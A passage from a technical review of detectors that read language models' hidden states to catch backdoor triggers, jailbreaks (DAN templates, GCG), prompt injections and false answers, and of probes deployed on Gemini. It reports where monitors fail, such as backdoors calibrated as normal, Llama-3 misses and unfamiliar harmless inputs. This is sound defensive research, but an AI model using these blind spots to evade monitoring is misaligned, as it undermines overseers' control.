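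The averages leave out one fine-tuned version of Llama-3 and one of Qwen2.5-14B, on which about 77 percent of triggered prompts went undetected. Min and colleagues exclude them because they misbehaved on ordinary prompts too, so the states for triggered and ordinary prompts nearly overlapped. The exclusion is reasonable in a study of dormant backdoors, and an operator would probably notice a model that insults people without a trigger. But the two models show how the method fails when the calibration examples already contain the misbehaviour, because it then counts as normal.

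Llama-3 was the weakest of the four even without that version. LCF missed 30 percent of the triggered prompts when a combination of triggers made the model refuse, and 12 percent with "BadMagic". A simpler monitor that used only the third-from-last layer missed 0.5 and 1 percent respectively. Combining all the layers seems to have diluted a signal that was clear in one of them.

Across all fine-tuned versions, the single-layer monitor missed 9.7 percent of attacks on Llama-3, 0.1 percent on Gemma-2 and 8.2 percent on Qwen2.5-14B. These rates are close to LCF's, and the monitor raised fewer false alarms than LCF on all three models. On Qwen2.5-7B it missed 14.2 percent, compared with LCF's 0.9 percent, because many of that model's backdoors show up in the middle layers. An operator would not know beforehand whether a single layer is enough for their model, which is the argument for using every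 layer.

CleanGen came closest of the rival defences. It compares the model's word choices with those of a trusted second model, which doubles the memory needed. It let through 1.3 percent of attacks on Llama-3, 3.7 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and 12.3 percent on Gemma-2. It also made between 1.6 and 3.6 percent of harmless answers incoherent, which is much less harm than LCF's false alarms cause. Where a trusted second model exists, CleanGen looks like the better choice for Llama-3.

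These results show that LCF catches the backdoors in one public benchmark, on open models of modest size, but it may be detecting the triggers' unusual wording rather than the backdoor itself. "BadMagic" and archaic English are unlikely to be common in a calibration set of ordinary instructions, and a clean model might also process them unusually. Running the triggered prompts through a model without the backdoor would distinguish between these explanations.

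### Jailbreaks, hidden instructions and false answers

To test LCF on jailbreaks, Min and colleagues used the original models without fine-tuning them. They tried three techniques: "DAN" templates that tell the model to play an AI without rules, milder requests to role-play, and GCG, which appends gibberish found by automatic search. They also tested the harmful requests without a jailbreak.

| Prompts flagged | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
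|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN templates | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Milder role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request alone | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Ordinary prompts (false alarms) | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

On Llama-3, LCF flagged a plainly harmful request only about twice as often as an ordinary one. It responded much more to the wording of the jailbreak than to the harm in the request. Qwen2.5-14B has the best detection rates but also the highest false-alarm rate, which implies a lower threshold that accounts for part of its advantage. The opposite control, a harmless question inside a DAN template or followed by gibberish, would be just as informative. If LCF flagged those as well, it would be detecting strange prompts rather than harmful ones.

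The injection tests used 100 emails and 100 programming questions, each in three versions: clean, with an injected written instruction, and with injected malicious code. LCF caught every text injection on all four models and in both settings, with false-alarm rates of 13 to 19 percent. On Llama-3, for example, an email about a payment scored 3.52, below the threshold of 5.15. With an added instruction to answer in a cipher, it scored 19.02. Min and colleagues checked that the scores had not risen merely because the injected versions were longer.

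Injected code was equally easy to catch in emails, where code looks out of place. In programming questions, the detection rate was 43 percent on Llama-3, 88 percent on Qwen2.5-7B, 91 percent on Gemma-2 and 100 percent on Qwen2.5-14B. In one case that Llama-3 missed, adding a malicious command lowered the score from 4.24 to 3.65, so an attack that resembles its surroundings can evidently look more normal than the harmless original.

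For these tests, Min and colleagues had to calibrate on clean emails and clean programming questions, because calibrating on a general set of instructions did not work for either setting. An assistant that handles both would need a calibration set for each, or a mixed set that might widen the range of what counts as normal.

LCF failed to predict false answers. On 817 questions designed to invite common misconceptions, its AUROC was between 0.475 and 0.580 on the three models tested. Min and colleagues point out that a question the model will get wrong doesn't have to look unusual as an input. Llama-3's z-scores were more widely spread on questions it got wrong, which hints at a different signal, but the difference in spread was borderline in Qwen2.5-7B and absent in Gemma-2.

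### Comparison with a detector trained on attacks

Min and colleagues also compared LCF with LLMScan, a detector that needs labelled attacks. LLMScan skips each layer in turn and records how the scores for the first output word change. It then replaces the prompt's tokens one at a time and records how the attention patterns change. A small neural network, trained separately for every model and type of attack, turns these measurements into a verdict. The table gives the AUROC of both detectors on the same jailbreak data:

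| Prompts | Llama-3-8B: LCF | Llama-3-8B: LLMScan | Qwen2.5-14B: LCF | Qwen2.5-14B: LLMScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN templates | 0.927 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| GCG | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Milder role-play | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Harmful request alone | 0.647 | 0.986 | 0.937 | 0.981 |

The bottom row shows that Llama-3 processes harmful requests differently from ordinary ones, but LCF mostly misses the difference. The average gap between the detectors shrinks from 0.16 on Llama-3 to 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B. Min and colleagues link this to model size, but only the two Qwen models allow a comparison within one family.

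LLMScan was tested on the same types of attack as those in its training data, so its near-perfect scores don't measure how well it would handle a new type. It is also slow, taking 65 to 113 passes through the model for each prompt, or roughly 5 to 25 seconds on the hardware used, while LCF uses the pass the model makes anyway.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can produce a correct output in an abnormal way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that answers "aeroplane". It may have recognised an aeroplane, or somebody may have trained it to give that answer whenever a checkerboard pattern appears. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, aims to flag the second case without a full understanding of either process. The detector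 starts with a trusted set of inputs on which the model is known to work normally, and estimates whether a new output arose in the same way.

Testing this idea requires a model that reaches its answers in two known ways. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced models that answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and follow a faulty rule when the name is Bob. The detector learns only from easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then has to distinguish hard questions with Bob from hard questions with Alice. This setup imitates the situation of a supervisor who can check only the easy cases.

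In the original test, a detector could succeed just by noticing that the name was not Alice. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) at EleutherAI replaced the two names with 16 for each role, calibrated on four of the Alice-like names and tested on others. With Mistral 7B and the Mahalanobis distance, detection stayed as hard or became harder on every task except modular addition.

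They tried many detectors, including the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a state is with how isolated its neighbours are. This can help when normal states lie on a curve. In the earlier example of normal states around a circle, the Mahalanobis distance missed a state at the centre. If the circle has a radius of 1 and holds 100 evenly spaced states, the central state's nearest neighbour is 1 unit away, about 16 times the distance between neighbours on the circle. The local outlier factor would therefore flag it. These are the average AUROCs for some of the detectors:

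| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on hidden states | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on hidden states | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Local outlier factor on estimated effects of attention heads | 0.850 | 0.730 |

The detectors' average scores on arithmetic tasks were between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models, but on the other five tasks their averages for Llama were between 0.42 and 0.53, about as good as guessing. On three of those five, Llama had not learned to behave differently for Bob on the test questions, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so on the other two, population and sentiment, but the detectors still did badly.

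Detection worked about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would differ. For the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROCs were 0.828 and 0.790 respectively. One would hope for this result from a method that is based on how an answer arises, but it would also happen if the detector were picking up the type of name in the prompt, which the fine-tuned model has to represent to choose its behaviour.

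Changing the detector made little difference. Results for the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* attributes most of the variation in results to the distance between the average hidden states for Alice and for Bob, which was smaller in Llama than in Mistral. A better scoring method cannot help much when the two kinds of processing produce similar hidden states.

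The team tried to get nearer to the mechanism by estimating how the model's choice between "yes" and "no" would change if each attention head produced its average output. Their *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no method of this type consistently beat those that use only hidden states. Scoring whole batches of new inputs together worked better than scoring them one at a time. Batch scoring suits a review of past conversations, but a live monitor usually has to decide on one conversation before the next arrives.

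Keenan and colleagues make small random changes to the model's weights instead of monitoring its hidden states. After each change, they measure how likely the altered model still is to give the original output on a new input, and how well it does on the trusted examples. If the two measurements rise and fall together over many changes, the new output probably depends on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones. A low correlation triggers the alarm. They reason that a backdoor must be in parts of the weights that hardly affect normal behaviour, because otherwise ordinary testing would reveal it.

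Their method achieved an AUROC of at least 0.98 for the types of backdoor they tried in language models. On a benchmark of backdoored image classifiers, its average effectiveness rating was 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. They describe the evidence beyond backdoors as preliminary. The method is also harder to run live than LCF, because every new input has to pass through many altered versions of the model.

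### Neighbours, loops and learned distributions

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, MTK, that compares each new prompt with a fixed bank of harmless and harmful reference prompts. At each layer, MTK ranks the reference prompts by how close they are to the new prompt and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. If the closest reference prompt is harmless, its rank is 1, and if 40 harmful ones are closer, the first harmless one has rank 41. The sequence of ranks across layers describes the new prompt's path, and an outlier detector trained on the paths of harmless prompts flags the path if it is abnormal.

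The idea is that a jailbreak starts near the harmful request it disguises and moves towards harmless prompts in later layers, while a harmless prompt stays near other harmless prompts throughout. Ranks also avoid the problem that distances can differ greatly in scale between layers. On Llama-2-7B, the average AUROC over ten types of jailbreak was 0.94. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent on ordinary prompts, MTK detected 95 percent of jailbreaks and flagged only 2 percent of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request for help with a bomb-shaped cake.

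MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks, but its reference bank requires known harmful requests, so it isn't calibrated on normal behaviour alone. That may be why it handles the cake example so well. The bank lets it compare a prompt with real harmful requests, whereas LCF can only measure how unusual the prompt is.

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025) uses persistent homology to describe clouds of hidden states. Like the topological persistence score described earlier, this method tracks clusters and loops of states. Normal inputs produced many small, compact structures, while adversarial inputs produced fewer and larger ones in a more dispersed cloud. To turn this difference into an alarm, a monitor would first have to collect many states from one conversation, because a single state has no clusters or loops. Ordinary linear probes also separated the two groups accurately, but did not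 show how their shapes differ.

Another option is to fit a generative model to normal hidden states and raise an alarm when a new state is improbable under it. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) fits a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. The paper suggests that a high error on a new state might mean the state is unusual, but leaves this for future work.

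Johnston and colleagues tested a generative model called a normalizing flow, which learns to transform hidden states into a simple distribution whose probabilities are easy to compute. On Llama, the flow's probabilities gave an average AUROC of only 0.581, while applying the Mahalanobis distance to the flow's output gave 0.737. The flow had learned from the original model, before the fine-tuning that introduced Alice and Bob, whereas the Mahalanobis distance used the trusted examples. The weak result could therefore be due to either a poor definition of normal or a fault in generative models.

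### Harmless inputs from unfamiliar sources

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested several of these approaches on a larger scale, using six models of 1.5 to 26 billion parameters and about 206,000 safe examples per model. Their detectors use the hidden state at the last token of the model's answer, so they run after the answer is finished. The harmful examples were requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks.

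The paper's simplest new method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. Typically, about 100 of 16,384 features are active. The method sorts the safe examples into clusters and keeps only the features that are active most often. A new state's score is its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, measured on those features.

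Chen and colleagues argue that this works because safe states are locally simple. Within a typical cluster for Llama 3 8B, 22 directions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the features most often active there. This claim is narrower and better supported than the claim that a single smooth manifold covers all of language. They use the number to justify the design, not as an alarm score.

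The detection results give less support to the idea that an alarm must exploit this structure. Averaged over the five larger models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.904, while plain Mahalanobis distance, which uses no clusters, reached 0.893. The most local version of the method, which chooses separate features for each cluster, lowered the AUROC to 0.790. A mixture of Gaussians, one of the simplest generative models, was the best unsupervised method on two of the six models.

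A detector with an AUROC around 0.9 can still miss many harmful cases when the false-alarm rate is kept low. On Llama 3 8B, the new method had an AUROC of 0.937 but detected only 46 percent of harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. A linear probe trained on labelled harmful examples detected 91 percent.

In a further test, Chen and colleagues added harmless examples from two collections absent from the safe set, one of sentence-completion questions and the other of ordinary requests for help. The first row below averages over the three kinds of harmful material, so it is only approximately comparable with the other rows.

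| AUROC of the new method | Qwen2 1.5B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless inputs from familiar sources | 0.762 | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.856 |
| With two unfamiliar harmless sources added | 0.265 | 0.522 | 0.712 | 0.386 | 0.750 | 0.454 |
| After adjustment with labelled examples | 0.986 | 0.973 | 0.978 | 0.985 | 0.969 | 0.962 |

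An AUROC below 0.5 means that harmless inputs tended to score as more abnormal than harmful ones. This happened on three of the six models, even though the inputs were just ordinary requests for help and sentences to complete.

The adjustment in the last row uses 1 percent of the harmful examples and 1 percent of the new harmless ones. The two groups fall into different clusters, so a few labels are enough to correct the scores cluster by cluster. But this adjustment uses examples of harm, and its new harmless examples came from the same two sources as the test. A third unfamiliar source could cause the same problem.

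## Detectors trained on labelled examples

An alarm calibrated only on normal behaviour measures distance from the average. It has to treat every kind of deviation alike, because its data doesn't show which deviations are harmful. A detector trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless cases can learn a boundary between the two groups.

A calculation shows how much labelled examples can help. Suppose the 4,096 numbers in a harmless state vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The distance of such a state from the average is then about 64, give or take 0.7. Suppose harmful requests shift the state by 4 units in one particular direction. The shifted states are typically about 64.1 from the average, so an alarm based on distance would have an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing. A linear probe that has learned the direction ignores variation in all other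 directions and reaches an AUROC of 0.998.

A probe trained on labelled examples relies on future harm shifting the hidden state in the same direction as the labelled harm did. The probe also learns any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples. If the harmful examples are longer than the harmless ones, it may learn to measure length.

### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. These include requests for medical or investment advice, which may be innocent.

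The researchers generated their training examples with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When they asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the messages relied too much on a few telltale words. So they had it invent situations first and then write messages for each one in varied tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and they discarded those with middling ratings. Finally, they removed messages that a simple word-counting classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

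The probes use the hidden states at layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The main probe combines information from all the tokens, weighting some more than others (the section on deployed systems has the formulas). McKenzie and colleagues tested it on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental health posts and attempts to provoke harmful answers. Its average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. It needed about a millionth of their computation, not counting the computation of the hidden states, which Llama already does to generate its answer.

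At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the best probe detected 43 percent of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor detected 55 percent. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm affects a user. They propose a cascade in which the probe scores every conversation, a language model also scores the uncertain ones, and the two scores are averaged. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model as the second stage, checking 40 percent of the conversations worked as well as checking all of them with that model alone. Even a second model that was worse than the probe improved the result, so the two probably make different mistakes.

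The rule for choosing uncertain cases would need to change before it is used on real conversations. It selects the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median, which makes sense in these tests because half the examples are high-stakes. If only 1 percent of real conversations were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary harmless ones, and the rule would send those to the second model.

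Handwritten test prompts revealed some of what the probe had learned. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but as low-stakes when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It could also misclassify high-stakes prompts as low-stakes, such as one advocating "responsible money laundering", or a request for a Barcelona itinerary followed by a request for instructions on harassing people.

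GPT-4o labelled the test collections as well as the training data, so the AUROC measures how well the probe reproduces GPT-4o's judgement. Human annotators agreed substantially with GPT-4o, sometimes more than with one another. But the researchers removed ambiguous cases from the tests, which an operator cannot do with real conversations.

Labelled examples from the setting where a monitor will run can improve it a great deal. Adding 32 examples from the same source as a test collection clearly improved the probe, and with more examples it outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because the language-model monitors received no such examples. The section on audits covers tests of these probes at fixed thresholds.

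### More computation for harder cases

A cascade can also consist entirely of probes. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe and add more complicated terms only if its score is inconclusive:

$$s_n(z) = w_0 + w \cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{n} \sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r} \cdot z)^k$$

Here $z$ is the average hidden state over the prompt's tokens, and the other quantities are learned in training. The first two terms form an ordinary linear probe. Squaring $u \cdot z$ produces products of pairs of entries of $z$, cubing it produces products of three, and the published version goes up to fifth powers. These products help when harm depends on a combination of entries. For example, if prompts are harmful exactly when two entries have the same sign, no flat boundary can separate them from harmless prompts, but the product of the two entries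 can.

Training fits the linear probe first, then adds one power at a time and leaves the earlier terms unchanged, so the calculation can stop after any power and still give a usable score. With cut-offs at 0.1 and 0.9, for example, a prompt that scores 0.03 on the linear probe would need no further calculation, while one that scores 0.4 would go on to the squared terms.

Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them deliberately deceptive. They report F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are right and equals 100 for a perfect detector:

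| Test F1 | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss 20B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 83.2 |
| Small neural network | 88.5 | 85.5 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| Polynomial with all five powers | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 84.5 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe by at most 1.4 points, although the gain reached 10 percent for some categories of harm on some models. Both scored 9 to 13 points higher on examples set aside from the training data than on the test set. Training data that better matches real prompts would probably help an operator more than a more flexible boundary.

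The cascade came close to the full polynomial's F1 while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. Each extra power has 64 times as many parameters as a linear probe, but skipping these powers saves little computation compared with what Gemma uses. For a state of 4,096 numbers, the whole polynomial has only about a million parameters and runs once per prompt, whereas Gemma needs roughly 27 billion multiplications for every token. Adaptive computation saves far more when the larger stage is another language model.

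Oldfield and colleagues also hoped that the products would make verdicts easier to explain. For a prompt asking how to build a nuclear bomb, the linear and squared terms gave a score of 18.11 before conversion to a probability. The pairs of numbers that contributed most added only 0.005 each. They acknowledge that this explanation, though exact, has no obvious meaning to a person.

### Hidden State Forensics

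*Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Hidden State Forensics as a general way to detect jailbreaks, hallucinations and backdoors. It uses the same procedure for each threat, but each threat needs its own labelled examples and classifier.

Zhou and colleagues began by checking whether normal and abnormal inputs differ inside Llama-2-7B. For each threat, they took 400 pairs of inputs and used t-SNE to plot the outputs of the last block's attention and feed-forward parts. Abnormal inputs mostly fell in different regions from normal ones. They also measured the dissimilarity between states in the original space, which is better evidence because t-SNE can exaggerate clusters. In one comparison, the average dissimilarity was 0.333 between normal inputs and jailbreaks, and 0.167 among normal inputs. They infer a clear decision boundary from this, but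 the averages don't establish one because they don't show how often individual inputs overlap. Jailbreaks also tend to differ from ordinary instructions in length and style, which may account for some of the difference.

The detector uses the state at the last input token. It selects the attention and feed-forward parts where the average normal and average abnormal activations differ most in direction. A light version counts how many neurons in each selected part exceed a threshold, which gives 32 numbers for Llama-2-7B. The full version uses every activation value in half as many parts, which gives about 65,000 numbers. A small neural network then classifies the input.

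| Accuracy | Light version, average of four models | Full version, range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 97.4% | 99.0–99.7% |
| Hallucinations | 82.7% | 88.2–91.9% |
| Backdoors | 92.0% | 99.3–100% |

The backdoor result is the least useful to an operator. Zhou and colleagues trained the classifier on the same data they had used to plant the backdoors, which included hundreds of examples of the triggers "BadMagic" and "Discussing OpenAI". Anyone who had that data could search prompts for those words. LCF did worse on some models, but it needs only harmless examples, so an operator can use it without knowing the trigger.

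In the hallucination test, Zhou and colleagues paired each question with a correct or false answer from a dataset, not one written by a model, and ran the model over the text. In three of the four datasets, the input also included the relevant facts, which the false answer would contradict. The fourth, TruthfulQA, did not include them, and there the full version of the detector averaged 68 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So the detector may mostly be recognising contradictions within the input, which is useful for checking summaries but not for catching a false claim made from memory.

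For jailbreaks, Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on two collections of attacks that were not in its training data, a test that LLMScan lacked. The full version caught at least 91 percent of the attacks on every model, and the light version caught between 71 and 100 percent. But they don't report false alarms on harmless prompts from new sources, and several of the detectors calibrated on safe examples had failed on such prompts. Their ordinary prompts all came from one collection of instructions, so a detector could do well by learning to recognise that collection.

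The detector increased processing time by 5 to 12 percent on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and by less than 2 percent on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Most of the delay came from copying hidden states out of the model.

### Distances to three labelled regions

With labels, a distance-based detector can also compare a response with more than one group of examples. Xu's Dartmouth thesis, *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, measures how close a response lies to earlier harmless answers, refusals, and answers that complied with a harmful request.

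Xu gave the small model Llama-3.2-1B 800 harmless prompts and 800 harmful ones. Each harmful prompt ended in a string of text that an automatic search had found to encourage compliance. The model still refused 752 times and complied only 47 times. For each response, Xu averaged the states of the first eight tokens at every layer, then measured the average distance $d$ to the five nearest training examples of each kind. The detector's score is

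$$\text{score}(z) = d(z, \text{refused}) - d(z, \text{accepted})$$

A high score means the response is closer to past compliance than to past refusals. The comparison matters because the distance to the "accepted" region alone would be misleading. Compliant test responses were on average 2.98 from that region and 2.91 from the "refused" one, so they were slightly closer to the wrong region. Refusals were much more tightly grouped, averaging 1.33 from other refusals, and this difference lets the score rank the two kinds of response well.

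The AUROC was 0.960 at layer 9, which had separated the groups best in training. The test set contained 226 refusals and only 14 compliant responses. The published accuracy of 88.3 percent and F1 of 0.481 imply that the detector caught 13 of the 14 compliant responses and raised false alarms on 27 refusals, so about two-thirds of its alarms were wrong. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been more accurate, at 94 percent. Xu recognises that the result is stronger as a ranking than as a yes-or-no decision.

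A text filter might do nearly as well, because the first eight tokens of a refusal often contain words such as "I can't", and Xu's labels came partly from a program that looks for refusal language.

Xu also tried to turn compliance into refusal by adding the difference between the average refused and average accepted states to the model's hidden states as it wrote. At the best strength, this stopped 11 of the 14 harmful answers and changed none of 50 harmless ones. Fourteen cases is a small sample, and the thesis doesn't report a comparison with random directions.

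### Reading every layer

The hidden states of an answer form a grid, with one row per layer and one column per token. The high-stakes probes use a single row. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) uses a single column, the states of all the layers at the last token of the answer.

Their detector compresses each layer's state to 128 numbers. A small transformer then treats the layers as if they were successive words in a sentence, and learns which of them to give more weight. Suresh and colleagues tested it on two sets of factual questions and one of reasoning problems. The table gives the average AUROC for answers in which the model always chose the most probable token:

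| Model | Uncertainty of the output | Linear probe on the last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.690 | 0.777 | 0.781 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.786 | 0.852 | 0.866 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.804 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.628 | 0.702 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.697 | 0.661 | 0.681 |

The extra layers added between 0.001 and 0.025. The gains were slightly larger, up to 0.031, when the detectors were trained and tested on answers the model had sampled at random.

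The last layer is also a weak baseline, since a middle layer often makes a better probe. In another experiment, Suresh and colleagues trained detectors on one subject and tested them on another, across 20 pairs of subjects. Compared with a probe on whichever layer had done best in training, the all-layer detector ranged from 1.6 percent worse to 3.6 percent better, depending on the model. Even the better detectors may not transfer well. On Llama 7B, the all-layer detector's score fell from 0.820 on trivia questions to 0.574 on questions about which country a city is in.

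The benefit also doesn't seem to depend much on the small transformer. A simpler detector, which applied a linear classifier to the compressed layers placed side by side, scored 0.827 on the trivia questions. That was a little better than the transformer, and it did only slightly worse than the transformer on the unfamiliar questions.

These modest detectors were still useful for deciding when a model should try again. On average, 42 percent of the models' original answers were correct. When the detector flagged an answer, Suresh and colleagues had the model produce another by a different method, and they withheld the reply if the detector flagged that one too. They withheld 27 percent of replies this way, and 66 percent of the rest were correct. Withholding every flagged answer without a second attempt gave nearly the same accuracy, 68 percent, but left more than half the questions unanswered.

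A detector could also process the whole grid, much as an image classifier processes pixels. Its input would be far larger, because even at 128 numbers per state, a 500-token answer from a 32-layer model comes to about two million numbers. A detector trained on a few thousand labelled answers would then run a considerable risk of learning accidental differences between the labelled groups.

### Errors that output confidence does not reveal

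On Llama 3.1 8B, the uncertainty of the output predicted errors better than either probe in the table. Anyone who can see a model's word probabilities can calculate this uncertainty with almost no extra computation, so a probe for errors is useful only if it adds information that the uncertainty lacks. Carmichael tested whether probes do this on 13 models from six families, using the partial rank correlation described in the section on theory.

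He trained each probe on Wikipedia articles to pick out the tokens that the model predicted worse than expected from its confidence and the length of the hidden state.

Controlling for confidence and length reduced the correlation between the probe's score and the model's error from 0.549 to 0.282 in the smallest GPT-2, and by an average of 57.7 percent across the 13 models. More than half of the error signal that seems to come from the hidden states is therefore available from the output.

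Even that figure may overstate the probes' value. When Carmichael also controlled for how evenly GPT-2 spread its probability over possible next words, the correlation fell to 0.196. In a separate test, he trained a small neural network to predict errors from GPT-2's final layer. The correlation at the best layer was 0.290, but only 0.099 remained after he also controlled for that network's predictions.

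A picture of the hidden states would be unlikely to show the probe's direction, because that direction was almost at right angles to the direction of greatest variation. The first ten principal components together captured only 3.7 percent of the probe's direction.

How much survives also differs greatly between models. Carmichael treats a correlation of 0.21 or more as healthy and 0.15 or less as a collapse:

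| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Correlation after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 0.286 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.093 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0.313 |

The Pythia models are the best test, because their developers trained them all on the same text with nearly the same methods. The signal collapsed in both sizes with 24 layers and 16 heads, and in a second version of the 1.4B model trained on text without duplicates. It did not collapse in the 1B model, which is between those two sizes. Where the signal had collapsed, neither a different layer nor a more complicated probe restored it.

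Carmichael concludes that architecture determines whether errors are readable. But in his table, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B have the same numbers of layers and heads as Llama 3.1 8B, and their errors remained readable while Llama's did not. The training recipe clearly matters too, as he accepts. Within Pythia, 24 layers and 16 heads always occur together, so the data can't separate their effects, and three runs are little evidence for a general rule.

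The collapse develops during training. Pythia 1.4B had a correlation of 0.314 after 1,000 steps. The correlation fell below the threshold by about step 16,000, recovered for a time and ended at 0.106, while the model's predictions of text kept improving. An operator therefore can't assume that a newer version of a model will be as easy to monitor as the last, even if it performs better. Further training to follow instructions, however, left the correlation about the same or higher in the seven models compared.

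A low value on Carmichael's measure doesn't rule out other kinds of monitoring. Llama 3.1 8B scored low on it, but Zhou and colleagues separated jailbreaks from ordinary prompts almost perfectly in the model's instruction-tuned version. Recognising a type of input is a different task from recognising that a confident prediction is wrong.

Where the signal remains, a probe can find errors that a confidence check misses. Carmichael applied probes trained on Wikipedia to question-answering tasks without retraining them, and set them to flag 20 percent of cases. In seven of nine model-task combinations, the errors that the probe caught and the confidence check missed made up between 10.9 and 13.4 percent of all errors. The choice of training text still mattered. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe trained on Wikipedia reached a correlation of 0.255, while one trained the same way on general web text scored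 −0.029.

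## Monitors running in deployed systems

A few companies now run probes on live systems. Google uses them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to its Gemini models, and OpenAI uses them to screen the activity of its own agents. Anthropic also uses probes. Live prompts can differ in length and kind from anything in a probe's training set, so the probe's dependence on that data matters more in deployment than in the laboratory. Google's researchers have published a detailed account of how they dealt with this problem.

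### Cyber misuse in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports experiments at Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes that Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates below come from the experiments, not from live traffic.

Cyber misuse is hard to detect because harmful requests closely resemble legitimate ones. A student may ask how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach, and a developer may ask Gemini to check code for weaknesses. Google can accept an occasional false alarm on such questions but wants almost none on the far more common requests unrelated to security.

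The probes use the hidden states of one layer near the middle of the model, and they score only what the user sends. If the score exceeds a threshold, Google can apply a safeguard instead of letting the model answer as usual. The researchers leave monitoring the model's answers to future work.

Their training data contained ordinary prompts, harmless security questions, and attack prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens that cybersecurity experts had labelled. It also included artificial conversations, some of which turned malicious only after several exchanges. None of the training prompts was very long, although Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens.

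Training a probe on long prompts is possible but expensive. In a model as wide as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one layer's states for a million-token prompt would fill about 8 gigabytes, and a training set needs many prompts. The researchers' full set of long-prompt states did not fit in their accelerators' memory, and moving data in and out made training 22 times as expensive. So they looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

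### From token scores to a prompt score

A probe can give every token in a prompt a score, but the monitor needs one score for the whole prompt. The simplest rule is to average. With $h_j$ for the hidden state at token $j$, $w$ for the probe's weights and $n$ for the number of tokens, the mean probe computes

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot h_j$$

(All the formulas here leave out the constant that the probe adds at the end.)

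A moving-average probe uses the same weights but follows the score along the text and keeps the highest value it reaches:

$$m_j = \alpha\,(w\cdot h_j) + (1-\alpha)\,m_{j-1}, \qquad f_{\text{moving}} = \max_j m_j$$

The running score starts at $m_0=0$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value Kramár and colleagues used, each new token contributes half of the score and everything before it contributes the other half.

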